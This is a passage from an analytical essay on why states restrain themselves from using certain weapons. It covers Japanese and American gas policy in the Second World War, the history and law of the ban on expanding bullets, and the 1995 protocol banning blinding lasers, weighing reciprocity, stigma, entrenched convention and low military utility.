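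The army gave its commanders a similar order when Japan attacked the Western powers that December. After the war, the US Army's chemical staff in Tokyo questioned Japanese leaders about it for the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946). Most said that using gas against the West would have needed the emperor's personal decision, while the chief of the army general staff could authorise its use in China.

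Hideki Tojo, prime minister for most of the war, told the investigators that the general staff had wanted to use gas against the Americans in 1944, especially in the Mariana Islands, and that he had forbidden it. He gave three reasons: Japan's obligations under international law, America's much greater capacity to produce gas, and the exposure of Japan's crowded cities to air attack. The first reason is less believable than the other two, because Tojo was facing trial for war crimes and legal obligations had not stopped the same army from using gas in China.

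### The warning of June 1942

American officials knew about Japan's use of gas before the United States entered the war. On 15 November 1941 Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the head of army intelligence, sent a summary to the president and other senior officials. Miles doubted the Chinese totals and said investigators had confirmed few of the reports, but he called the evidence conclusive in some cases. He predicted that Japan would use gas "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable". Wakabayashi finds remarkably little concern for the victims in the file.

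In May 1942, Churchill promised to treat a German gas attack on Russia as an attack on Britain. The Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, later gave Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles a telegram describing gas shells and bombs in eastern Chekiang province and recalling the earlier gas attack at Ichang. Welles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that China wanted the United States to threaten retaliation as Churchill had. Welles replied that only the president could make such a fundamental decision.

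In a statement on 5 June 1942, Roosevelt warned that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other Allied nation, the United States would regard such action "as though taken against the United States". He promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

Roosevelt's wording resembled Churchill's, but his task was harder. Churchill was trying to deter Germany from gas attacks it had not clearly begun, so he could count every month without one as a success. Roosevelt was telling Japan to stop using gas after nearly five years, and if Japan used it in China again, he would have to act or show that he had not meant the warning. Thomas Schelling called threats like Churchill's deterrence and threats like Roosevelt's compellence, which he thought was usually harder.

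Japan kept using gas in China. Tojo and Field Marshal Shunroku Hata, who had commanded in central China, said the policy of using irritants there remained in force until at least late 1944. Chinese documents allege attacks as late as May 1945. In July 1942 the Chinese ambassador in London submitted a detailed appeal to the Pacific War Council, but Britain, the United States and the other members ignored it. Two American officers inspected Chinese gas casualties near Hengyang in June 1944, so the US government had reason to know about the attacks.

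By then Roosevelt had issued a broader warning. In June 1943 he promised retaliation for gas attacks on any Allied nation and said the United States would never use gas unless its enemies used it first. He also said he had been "loath to believe" any nation would be willing to use such weapons, although a year earlier he had cited authoritative reports that Japan was using them. By the plain terms of both statements, Japan had already given him grounds to retaliate.

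Japanese soldiers threw hydrogen cyanide grenades at American troops on Guadalcanal in January 1943, and others lit irritant candles elsewhere in the islands. SIPRI attributes these incidents to desperate local commanders or individual soldiers acting without permission from Tokyo. The United States did not reply with gas. Japan was also prepared to overlook small-scale Allied use to avoid a general gas war. Both governments apparently distinguished a local breach from a decision by the enemy's high command, so a single violation did not have to end restraint, as it would under grim trigger, the strategy of never forgiving a violation.

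### Why the United States did not retaliate

In 1942 the United States could not have carried out much of its threat. It had entered the war poorly prepared for gas warfare, and it had no bases from which bombers could regularly reach Japan. American inaction that year, and probably the next, does not count as restraint, because a restrained state must be able to retaliate in kind.

Later the United States had plenty of gas, but little of it was in the Pacific. Planners intended to answer a Japanese gas attack on American troops with heavy gas raids on Japan, after which gas bombs would make up a quarter of the total bomb tonnage. In mid-July 1945 they calculated that this would take 1,139,000 chemical bombs in the first month, but the theatre had only 248,000. Making up the shortage of chemical weapons before the planned invasion of Kyushu would have required about 48 shiploads.

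Those figures explain why the United States could not have started a large gas war at short notice, but they don't fully explain why it was still unready after three years. Theatre commanders had refused to give up shipping space to gas, and SIPRI thinks this kind of military reluctance came at least as much from institutional and psychological resistance as from a reasoned view of the weapon's usefulness. Frederic Brown, whose study of American policy SIPRI relies on, concluded that armies' failure to accept gas as a normal weapon restrained them more than fear of retaliation did. Stigma may therefore have been partly responsible for the shortage. But the commanders were short of ships, and they may have left gas behind simply because they preferred more shells.

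Britain's exposure to German gas better explains American restraint until May 1945. If the United States had gassed Japanese troops, Germany would have had an excuse to use gas in Europe, where British cities were within its reach. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes American policy as reflecting the alliance that controlled it, with conduct "at times in conflict with declaration". Washington may have calculated that retaliating on China's behalf would harm Britain more than it would help China. This explanation again relies on fear of retaliation, here against an ally, and does not require stigma.

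Roosevelt's own hatred of gas also mattered. In 1934 the army and navy had authorised the use of gas from the start of any war. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, ended that policy in April 1942 by requiring War Department approval, and in December the decision passed to the president. Planners assumed that he would reject any proposal to use gas first. According to one account, the atmosphere in Washington "suddenly permitted consideration of chemical warfare" after Roosevelt died in April 1945. If so, much of the apparent taboo was his personal opposition. But the official historians of the Chemical Warfare Service, the army's gas branch, write that military leaders would have argued with Roosevelt if they had seriously thought him wrong, which is a reason to doubt that the restraint depended so heavily on him.

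### Marshall, Leahy and the summer of 1945

By late May 1945 Germany had surrendered, Roosevelt was dead and American troops were suffering heavy losses on Okinawa. These conditions were the war's best test of stigma, although they lasted barely three months.

On 29 May Marshall raised the use of gas with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to notes by Stimson's assistant John McCloy, Marshall suggested using it in a limited way against the last pockets of Japanese resistance on outlying islands, away from civilians. He said it need not be the newest or deadliest gas, and he thought it no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. Many Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves, where using gas seemed likely to result in fewer American deaths than an assault. The Chemical Warfare Committee had gone much further, calculating that unrestricted gas warfare would force Japan to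 surrender within three months, but the War Department's planners were less confident.

Thomas Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) offers one explanation for Marshall's change of mind. Dolan argues that a weapons taboo weakens when it conflicts with another deeply held value. Most people would be ashamed to trade a moral rule for money or convenience, but when the rule conflicts with saving their own soldiers' lives, considering a breach can feel like a duty. Such a taboo would hold against the ordinary temptations of war and weaken when casualties were worst. Marshall's argument that gas was no crueller than fire fits this account, since it made using gas easier to justify morally. But the argument also fits the possibility that he had never felt much stigma and had only now found a use for gas.

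Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then to Truman, opposed the idea as soon as he heard of it. SIPRI quotes him as saying that gas would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of", but according to his memoirs he said this in a wartime conversation about germ warfare. The quotation is therefore weaker evidence than his opposition in 1945, which SIPRI thinks must have discouraged the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

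On 19 June the Joint Chiefs ordered more chemical weapons for the Pacific but gave them no shipping priority. They never seriously debated using gas first, and they did not ask Truman to authorise it or to raise it with the Allies at Potsdam in July. Stigma could explain the delay, since officials who find an option shameful may prefer not to put it on the agenda. The Chiefs had other reasons to wait. American intelligence overestimated Japan's gas stocks and thought Japan could retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Gas bombs would also have competed for casings with incendiaries, which had caused some 93,000 casualties in Tokyo in a single raid in March.

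The raid on Tokyo makes it hard to attribute American restraint with gas to a general concern for civilians. American leaders burned cities and, in August, destroyed two with atomic bombs. A stigma against gas could explain why they treated it differently, but so could the fact that gas would have added little to fire and atomic bombs. Japan surrendered before the invasion scheduled for November, so nobody had to decide whether to use gas on the beaches of Kyushu.

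### What soldiers and civilians thought

Stigma has to be shared, so the views of people outside the high command matter too. In 1944 the US military surveyed a representative sample of its enlisted soldiers in Hawaii, who might soon have to fight Japan, a country that had used gas. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses the declassified answers. Up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan in some circumstances, with 24 per cent in favour of using it first and 67 per cent only in retaliation.

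The 91 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with a taboo that forbids gas under all conditions. Most soldiers opposed starting a gas war, but we can't tell from the survey how many did so out of moral conviction and how many feared retaliation. The majority who wanted gas only in retaliation apparently didn't think Japan's attacks in China were enough to justify it, or they would have had reason to support using it at once. They probably meant retaliation for gas attacks on Americans.

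The study's other finding is better evidence of moral, or at least visceral, aversion. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in a new training exercise were less likely to support using chemical weapons. If they were otherwise similar to the rest, the exposure itself probably changed their minds. Tear gas is milder than mustard gas, and the soldiers learned nothing from the exercise about Japan's ability to retaliate. However, the exercise may have made them afraid of being gassed themselves as much as sympathetic to anyone they might gas.

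Civilians became more willing to use gas as the war went on. In polls reported by the National WWII Museum, 75 per cent disapproved of gassing the Japanese in September 1944, 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June, after the worst of the fighting on Okinawa. In March, pollsters asked about using gas "if it would shorten the war", which is the kind of conflict between values that Dolan describes. SIPRI reports support of 23 per cent in September 1944, very close to the share of soldiers in Hawaii who favoured first use, and 40 per cent in June 1945 if gas would reduce American casualties. The wording differed between polls, so the trend is only approximate.

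Newspapers had called for using gas earlier. In February 1944, the *Washington Times Herald* ran the headline "You can cook 'em better with gas". Price thinks that racist propaganda against the Japanese made gas more acceptable to Americans, which fits his view that the taboo applies among people who regard each other as civilised.

The museum argues that public opposition was the most important reason for American restraint. SIPRI doubts that opinion had much influence on planning late in the war. The polls support SIPRI's view, because disapproval was falling just as officials began to consider gas, and the government did not try to encourage or reverse the change. By the summer of 1945 a slim majority still disapproved of using gas, but one of the country's most respected generals did not. Stigma seems to have mattered more in earlier years, when it helped to keep gas out of ordinary planning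 and to give control of the decision to a president who opposed it.

### A threat not carried out

If states simply copied an enemy's last move, as reciprocity predicts, the United States would have used gas against Japan once it had the means. Roosevelt had said in advance that he would treat a gas attack on China as an attack on the United States, and Japan kept using gas there. The victim was an ally, and the early years don't count because the United States was unready, but American restraint still survived a real defection, which simple reciprocity can't explain.

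A narrower version of the reciprocity theory can explain American restraint. In this version, each government retaliates only for serious attacks on its own forces, whatever it promises its allies. The United States would then have had no reason to use gas for China's sake, and its detailed plans to retaliate for attacks on American troops would have been sincere. The soldiers in Hawaii seem to have thought this way. On this reading, reciprocity did operate between Japan and the United States, but it did not extend to China.

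Breaking the promise should still have made American threats less credible. In the repeated game, a threat restrains an enemy only if the enemy expects its opponent to carry it out, and Japan had watched the United States fail to do so for years. A senior Japanese officer told interrogators after the war, "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare." SIPRI thinks such confidence probably came from American inaction over China.

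But Japan did not act on that confidence. Although its army continued to use gas on the Chinese, it recalled gas munitions from front-line troops in the summer of 1944, as American bombers came within range of Japanese cities. The army wanted to keep any isolated unit from provoking retaliation.

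## Entrenched convention: expanding bullets

Fear of retaliation and dislike of the weapon both helped keep gas off the battlefield, but neither explains very well why armies avoid expanding bullets. Retaliation with expanding bullets would make some wounds worse but wouldn't endanger cities, and police officers and hunters use the same kind of bullet without disgrace. Yet armies kept jacketed bullets as standard issue through both world wars, even while accusing each other of using expanding ones. One possible reason is that they had already built their rifles, ammunition stocks and manuals around jacketed bullets.

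### What an expanding bullet does

A bullet's kinetic energy is E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 14-gram bullet arriving at 600 metres per second carries about 2,500 joules. The wound depends more on how much of that energy the bullet transfers to the body than on the total. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), early versions of the British .303 rifle bullet kept their shape and transferred only about 20 per cent of their energy. The expanding version flattened into a mushroom, slowed sharply and transferred about 80 per cent. For the 14-gram bullet above, those shares would be about 500 and 2,000 joules.

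The bullet's energy pushes the surrounding tissue aside and opens a large cavity, which shrinks again within milliseconds. The compression destroys tissue well beyond the bullet's track, and the liver is especially vulnerable.

For most of the nineteenth century, ordinary military bullets did something similar, because they were soft lead. Sweden proposed banning such bullets at a conference in Brussels in 1874, but most continental armies used them and replacing them would have cost too much. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that smokeless powder removed this objection, because it put so much force on a bullet that the lead needed a hard metal jacket. By the 1890s, armies had paid for jacketed bullets because they wanted the new powder's power, not to reduce suffering. A ban on expanding bullets would by then have cost most of them almost nothing.

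Britain was the exception, because its soldiers in India complained that the jacketed .303 bullet did not stop a charging man. Garibian's *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence* describes how army doctors gathered the evidence. In April 1895 one of them examined a prisoner shot by a firing squad, found small clean wounds, and doubted that the bullet "would stop a savage fanatical advance". Doctors on the Chitral expedition, on India's north-west frontier, reported that wounded men could walk considerable distances for treatment. The head of the ordnance factories noticed that their sample was skewed, because the Chitralis carried off their dead and the doctors had examined only men whom the bullet had failed to kill. Many officers also believed that Asians felt less pain than Europeans.

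The superintendent of the ammunition factory at Dum Dum designed a soft-pointed bullet and tested it on two bullocks. It was the ordinary bullet with the tip of the jacket missing, which left a little of the lead core bare. Andrew, in *Over a century of service*, traces the designs that followed:

| .303 round | Nose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark II | Fully jacketed | Standard from 1893; troops complained that it lacked stopping power |
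| Mark II* (the dum-dum) | Lead exposed at the tip | Used in India |
| Mark III | Hollow | Withdrawn almost at once because of production problems |
| Mark IV | Hollow | Used in Sudan; the jacket sometimes stuck in the barrel |
| Mark V | Hollow, with a harder core | Issued in October 1899 and soon withdrawn |
| Mark VI | Fully jacketed | Standard from 1904; almost a copy of the Mark II |
| Mark VII | Jacketed and pointed | Issued in 1910; the standard round from then on |

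### The argument at The Hague

The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The resulting Declaration commits its parties not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with a hard envelope that "does not entirely cover the core" or "is pierced with incisions".

The promise applied only in wars among its parties, so one outsider joining either side could release every belligerent from it, even if nobody had fired an expanding bullet.

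Britain's delegate, Major General Sir John Ardagh, defended the dum-dum on two grounds. One was that the best-known evidence against it was irrelevant, because Paul von Bruns, a surgeon at Tübingen, had used a different bullet in his alarming experiments. Garibian's account supports him on this. Von Bruns apparently used a German Mauser bullet whose jacket stopped a centimetre short of the tip, compared with two or three millimetres on the dum-dum.

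Ardagh's other argument was about colonial war. A "civilised soldier", he wrote, knows when he is wounded and seeks treatment, but a "fanatical barbarian" keeps charging and may cut off your head. A Russian delegate replied that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that nobody had proved the British bullet needlessly cruel and proposed a general ban on bullets that cause excessive injury. Other delegates feared endless disputes over what counted as excessive and preferred a rule about how a bullet is made, which an inspector can check by examining the jacket. On 22 June Britain and the United States were in what The Spectator called "a minority of two". Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013) gives the count as 22 to 2.

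Ardagh's colonial argument doesn't fully explain Britain's vote. Britain could have joined the Declaration and still fired expanding bullets at Afghan or Sudanese fighters, who did not fight for any state that had joined. Ardagh admitted he would have accepted the ban on those terms if he had been sure the current English bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". According to Hansard, War Office minister George Wyndham told Parliament in July that the hollow-nosed Mark IV had been the service bullet of the whole British Army since February 1898. Garibian nevertheless thinks the colonial motive was genuine, because the army in India was still asking in 1901 for expanding bullets to use only against "savage tribes". Britain probably wanted the bullets for both kinds of war, so its army would lose something it valued by giving them up.

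### South Africa, 1899 to 1902

The Declaration bound neither side in the South African War. Britain had not joined, and neither Boer republic appears in the UK government's 1907 list of parties.

British troops in South Africa already had expanding bullets. According to Hansard, Wyndham told Parliament on 10 July 1899 that the army had sent Mark IV ammunition there and that the bullet was "constructed to expand on impact". That same month the government ordered its commander in South Africa to issue only the jacketed Mark II on mobilisation. After war broke out in October, it ordered all hollow-point ammunition back to England. On 26 October Wyndham told Parliament that British troops had used no expanding bullets in the war.

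A few expanding bullets were still fired. Andrew reports that collectors have recovered British Mark IV rounds and Boer soft-point rounds from the battlefields. The Boers used hunting rifles as well as military ones, which probably explains some of the soft-point ammunition. A German professor who served with a Red Cross mission took home a collection of British dum-dums, but another account of the mission's work described dum-dum wounds as "excessively rare".

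The Boers' use of expanding bullets was a defection only in a loose sense, because the republics had never accepted the rule and the firing seems to have been scattered. Britain did not respond by restoring expanding bullets as standard issue, though it had them in stock and no treaty barred it from doing so. Its motives were mixed. The Mark IV had a dangerous fault, and most British newspapers had stopped defending expanding bullets. Race also mattered, since Britain later reissued the Mark V in Somaliland for use against the forces of Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, whom the British called the "Mad Mullah".

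The British decision of 1899 helped to create the entrenchment but can't be explained by it, because the expanding bullet was then the army's established equipment. By the time Britain joined the Declaration in August 1907, its factories had been making jacketed bullets as the standard round for more than three years. Even then, its military delegates advised joining only if everyone else did, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" when British soldiers had nothing similar.

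### Accusations in two world wars

Soon after the First World War broke out, German newspapers began accusing French soldiers and Belgian civilians of firing dum-dums. In September 1914 the Kaiser complained to President Wilson by telegram that his troops had found forbidden ammunition in a captured French position. France set up a commission to investigate German crimes, and the military government of Paris ordered hospitals to be searched for suspicious wounds, using X-rays where possible.

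Much of this was propaganda, and much of the rest was honest error. 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015) attributes the error to the pointed rifle bullets that the main armies had adopted in the previous fifteen years or so. Such a bullet is heavier at the back, and only its spin keeps it flying point first. Inside a body it often tumbles and can cause a wound at least as bad as a dum-dum's. Andrew reports that in British tests on freshly killed sheep and horses in 1911, the new Mark VII bullet tumbled in 63 per cent of the wounds.

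Few doctors in 1914 knew that ordinary bullets could cause large exit wounds. That August, two French doctors in Belgium examined a soldier with a tiny entry wound in his forearm and an exit wound twice the size of a palm. They declared that no ordinary bullet could have done it. The British surgeon W. F. Stevenson warned that wounds alone could not prove the use of expanding bullets, and that investigators needed the bullet itself or recognisable pieces of it.

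Some allegations had substance. Germany complained officially about an unjacketed, flat-nosed British revolver bullet, and Britain hastily withdrew it from the front, though it left similar revolver ammunition in service. Individual soldiers on various fronts filed down bullet tips or reversed bullets in their cases. A French artillery officer examined a German cartridge whose tip someone had cut crosswise, apparently with a vice and hacksaw, and suspected that the same person had altered a whole batch. Altered bullets flew badly and could damage the rifle. Germany also alleged that a part of the British rifle was meant to snap off bullet tips. 1914-1918-online finds no substance in the charge, although Andrew has broken off a tip that way.

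The best-documented breach was of a different rule, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which had banned explosive bullets. Austria-Hungary issued a bullet with a small explosive charge, officially so that gunners could see where their shots landed. The Swiss-based criminologist Rodolphe Reiss photographed wounds in Serbia that he attributed to it. It is still uncertain how often Austrian troops aimed these bullets at people and whether they had orders to.

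Some defections between 1914 and 1918 were therefore real, but they were small, local or quickly corrected. No major army replied by making an expanding bullet its standard rifle round, even though many people on both sides believed the enemy was cheating on a large scale. A government that keeps a rule it thinks its enemy has broken shows restraint, even if it is wrong about the enemy. But it is hard to know how far the German and French governments believed their own charges.

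The United States had never joined the Declaration, so its entry into the war in April 1917 released all the belligerents from it, if nothing had done so already. The armies still kept their jacketed bullets for the remaining nineteen months, so a legal obligation under the Declaration can hardly explain their restraint in that period.

American entry would have had the same effect in December 1941, but the Second World War provides a much weaker test. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, finds that people in both world wars used "dum-dum" to denounce their enemies. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* noted that no violation had been proven, but soldiers may still have fired such bullets between 1939 and 1945, since a terrible wound isn't enough to prove their use. Standard rifle rounds stayed jacketed, but without a documented defection by an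 army, this tells us little about how armies would have responded to one.

### Why police use them and armies mostly do not

After 1899 expanding bullets became common among hunters and police forces, including those of New York, France and several Swiss cantons. An expanding bullet is more likely to stop inside its target, so it is less likely to hit a bystander. Police ammunition also tends to carry less energy than a military rifle round, so the same design usually does less damage.

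Armies usually had little to gain from expanding bullets, so the temptation to use them was weak. Pointed bullets inflicted severe wounds without breaking the wording of the Declaration, and jacketed bullets go through cover better. A Dutch delegate at The Hague said privately that his country's colonial troops liked jacketed bullets for reaching enemies behind stockades and in jungle. But expansion did offer some advantage. The British Army wanted it badly in the 1890s, and some American soldiers have complained more recently that their standard rifle round was ineffective at the short ranges of urban fighting. Low utility doesn't explain why armies that wanted more stopping power generally looked for it in bullets with a closed jacket.

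Stigma explains part of that. Abbenhuis describes "dum-dum" as a label that marks its user as an enemy or a criminal, and Britain found the label embarrassing enough in 1914 to withdraw a revolver bullet during a war. Yet the stigma seems to attach more to the name and the setting than to the injury. Tumbling bullets escaped the stigma, although they could wound just as badly. Some campaigners have criticized police forces for using expanding bullets, but most forces that use them attract little notice.

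Equipment and training, unlike the other two explanations, account for how few people ever have to decide whether to use expanding bullets. A general with gas shells in his depot can ask for permission to fire them, but a rifleman fires whatever cartridges he gets, and can only make them expand by spoiling them with a file. A government that wanted to change the standard round would have to design a new one, test it in every weapon that fires it, and mass-produce it. Britain had trouble with all three of its hollow-nosed designs in the 1890s, even in peacetime and with its own factories.

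This explanation also has a weakness, because armies can change bullets when they see a reason. The .303 round went through ten official changes in its first twenty years. The ban steered those changes. Andrew describes the Mark VI as a stopgap until Britain could produce a more effective round that complied with the Hague rule, which became the Mark VII. By then, designers treated the ban as a fixed part of the specification, much like the width of the barrel.

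### The American objection

The ICRC regards the ban as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime, using the 1899 wording, and in 2010 the court's members extended that crime to civil wars. British, Canadian and Australian military manuals prohibit expanding bullets.

The United States still rejects a separate ban, as Crozier did. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, an expanding bullet is unlawful only if its makers or users calculated it to cause superfluous injury. In a 2013 review coordinated with the State Department, the department reaffirmed that the 1899 Declaration does not reflect customary law. The manual also cites police use as evidence that states do not find these bullets inherently inhumane. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited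 in the conduct of hostilities* rejects the comparison because police bullets often carry less energy and police face stricter rules about when to shoot.

The dispute is partly about why armies abstain, because customary law needs both a general practice and a belief that the law requires it. The American manual attributes the rarity of expanding bullets in war partly to technical problems, such as the risk of malfunction, and concludes that states have not been abstaining out of legal duty. This is a fair objection to inferring a legal belief from ammunition stocks alone. It is less persuasive given that many governments have put the prohibition in writing, in military manuals and the court's statute.

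More recent writing is more about the ban's reach than its existence. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, argues that the ban still matters because so many later legal instruments grew out of it. Trobec sees an exception emerging for soldiers on police-like operations, and points out that the Declaration does not cover bullets that wound just as severely by other means. He argues that lawyers should interpret the rule in light of changes in warfare, and that its core survives them. Coupland and Loye warned in 2003 that following the exact wording does not always prevent the large wounds it was meant to prevent.

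### What would break an entrenched convention

The ban on expanding bullets was originally meant to spare soldiers unnecessary wounds. Tumbling bullets weakened that reason within about a decade, but armies kept making bullets with closed jackets. The ban is an entrenched convention in that factories, training and military manuals now help maintain it.

Such a convention withstands isolated violations well. If enemy soldiers file down their bullets, the other side's factories still produce jacketed ones, and commanders who want to retaliate have nothing else to issue. A large and visibly successful violation might be different, but nobody has yet tested the convention that way. If an enemy gave every rifleman expanding bullets and won firefights because of them, the other side would have both a reason to change and a design to copy.

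Slower changes may be more dangerous. If more military operations come to resemble police work, more soldiers will carry expanding ammunition lawfully, and armies will acquire the stocks and training they now lack. The convention is also weaker whenever an army replaces its rifles, because it has to choose and test new ammunition anyway. Britain turned to expanding bullets in the 1890s, shortly after adopting a new rifle whose jacketed bullet disappointed the troops.

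## Low marginal utility: blinding lasers

A simple explanation for why armies have gone without blinding lasers is that the weapons aren't worth having. If so, an army would go on avoiding them even after an enemy used one. Entrenchment can hardly explain the restraint, because no army had issued blinding lasers in large numbers when states banned them in 1995, so none had built its equipment or training around the ban.

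### When abstaining pays whatever the enemy does

A weapon's marginal utility depends on what else a force can use. Suppose a sniper is firing from a window. A platoon with rifles, mortars and guided missiles can already kill him or drive him off, so a blinding laser helps only in the few cases where those would fail. The army has to decide whether that gain justifies the laser's price and weight, the training, the danger to its own soldiers' eyes, and any disgrace the laser would bring.

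Let the gain be worth 1 point and the costs 2, and let enemy lasers take away another 2. If a state scores 3 when neither side uses the weapon, its other scores follow:

| | Enemy abstains | Enemy uses blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | 1 |
| State uses them | 2 | 0 |

Abstaining scores one point higher in both columns, so it is what game theorists call a dominant choice. In the repeated game over gas, each side held back only if it cared enough about future retaliation. Here a state would hold back even if the war were ending tomorrow, and answering an adversary's lasers with its own would only lower its score from 1 to 0. This kind of restraint doesn't need reciprocity and can survive any defection.

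That holds only for these numbers. If a laser were the best defence against enemy laser crews, the gain in the right-hand column might rise from 1 to 3. Using it would then score 2, and abstaining 1. Cheaper lasers could also make using them the better choice, whether or not the enemy used them. If the gain were zero, leaving the weapon alone wouldn't count as restraint.

### How a laser injures the eye

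Lasers are dangerous because the eye's lens concentrates the beam on the retina. *Statement of Lt. Jack Daly* (1999), testimony to Congress by a US naval officer with laser injuries, puts the increase in intensity at about 100,000 times when the eye is focused on a distant source. Besides burning the retina, a powerful beam can cause bleeding inside the eye, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Some military lasers are invisible and cause no pain during exposure. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more of the beam.

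A dazzler has to blind temporarily without burning the retina, which is difficult across a range of distances because the beam is more intense closer to the source. Once the beam has spread well beyond its original width, its intensity in clear air falls roughly with the square of the distance. A dazzler that delivers a quarter of the harmful intensity at 400 metres therefore reaches the harmful level at about 200 metres.

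Newer designs are meant to solve this by measuring the range and adjusting the power. In 2018 the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 such devices, according to the safety guide *Laser blinding weapons*. In 1995 some eye specialists had thought it impossible to build a laser that could only blind temporarily.

### What Protocol IV forbids

Article 1 of Protocol IV bans the use of a laser weapon if it meets all of these conditions:

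- Its makers "specifically designed" it to blind, either as its only combat function or as one of several.
- The blindness is permanent, meaning irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. The Protocol equates this with visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. At 20/200, a person sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200.
- The weapon can do this to "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

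Parties may not transfer blinding lasers to anyone, but they may make and keep them. Dazzlers, rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack sensors remain lawful. Article 3 also exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate military use of lasers. Article 2 partly offsets this exemption by requiring "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training.

Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who had followed the negotiations, reads Article 2 in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) as ruling out orders to blind soldiers with any laser. She also argues that the exemption for optical equipment doesn't cover deliberately blinding someone who is using binoculars, because the beam would injure the person and leave the binoculars undamaged.

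The Protocol also covers only wars between states and civil wars, although Austria proposed during the negotiations that it apply in peacetime too. Most laser incidents since then have happened outside any armed conflict between the states involved.

### How the ban came about

Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare laser attacks on people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. In 1994 it published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas.

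By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed having one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

The United States had laser weapon programmes to protect. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified at least five American prototypes. The most advanced was the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The plan was to buy about 2,500, at up to $100,000 each.

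American policy then changed within weeks. On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty. The next day, after a review prompted by Human Rights Watch's findings and congressional pressure, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. The Vienna conference opened later that month, and the American wording shaped Article 1. On 5 October, the day the negotiators finished the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to end the LCMS programme. Perry wanted the United States to lead by "swearing off the development and use of lasers intentionally designed to blind people."

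### The alleged blinding weapons

Iranian soldiers suffered more than 4,000 documented eye injuries from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980–88, according to FAS's *Anti-Personnel Lasers*. The most likely source was the rangefinders on Iraqi tanks, which crews may have aimed at people on purpose. Reports that Iraq also had purpose-built blinding weapons remain unconfirmed. No treaty prohibited this at the time. Article 1 of the blinding-laser protocol still wouldn't cover a rangefinder, but Doswald-Beck reads Article 2 as forbidding an order to blind people with one. The claim that states banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in battle is therefore safe only for weapons designed to blind.

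In the 1991 Gulf War, Britain gave its ground forces protective goggles because it feared Iraqi lasers. The United States sent prototypes of two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, but didn't use them. A few prototypes could hardly have mattered in that campaign, so the decision not to use them is weak evidence of restraint.

China's ZM-87 is the clearest example of a weapon that Article 1 forbids. The Chinese company Norinco showed it at an arms fair in the Philippines in spring 1995, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* puts its blinding range at two to three miles and says Norinco built 22, several of which it apparently sold abroad. The Protocol came into force in July 1998 and China accepted it that November, so earlier sales broke no treaty. By 1996, Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn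 the weapon. Nobody has proved that anyone fired one at an adversary.

One possible case is the *Kapitan Man*, a Russian merchant ship that American intelligence suspected of spying on submarines. On 4 April 1997 Jack Daly and a Canadian pilot, Patrick Barnes, photographed it from a helicopter off Washington state. Both suffered eye injuries. Daly had retinal burns, and Barnes never flew again. By Daly's account, the Russians had almost a day's warning of the search that followed, and the State Department limited it to two hours in the ship's common areas. The searchers found no laser.

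Daly accused officials of a cover-up and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but military eye specialists supported his account of the injuries. They thought the source might have been a rangefinder, a laser for recording underwater sound, or an unknown device. The National Interest reports that it was believed to be a ZM-87, which goes beyond the specialists' evidence. Daly called the incident a direct violation of Protocol IV, but the Protocol was not yet in force and the incident happened in peacetime. According to Daly, the United States and Canada responded by cancelling surveillance flights of this kind.

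In March 2003, laser detectors sounded on two American Apache helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. Neither pilot was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that an internal intelligence analysis pointed to a ZM-87 in North Korean hands. But Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ* reported that the American military spokesman could not confirm North Korea was responsible, and that he said North Korea used laser rangefinders and target designators throughout its forces. A rangefinder would have set off the same alarm. If the weapon was a ZM-87 that China supplied after November 1998, China broke the ban on transfers, but there is no public evidence of such a sale.

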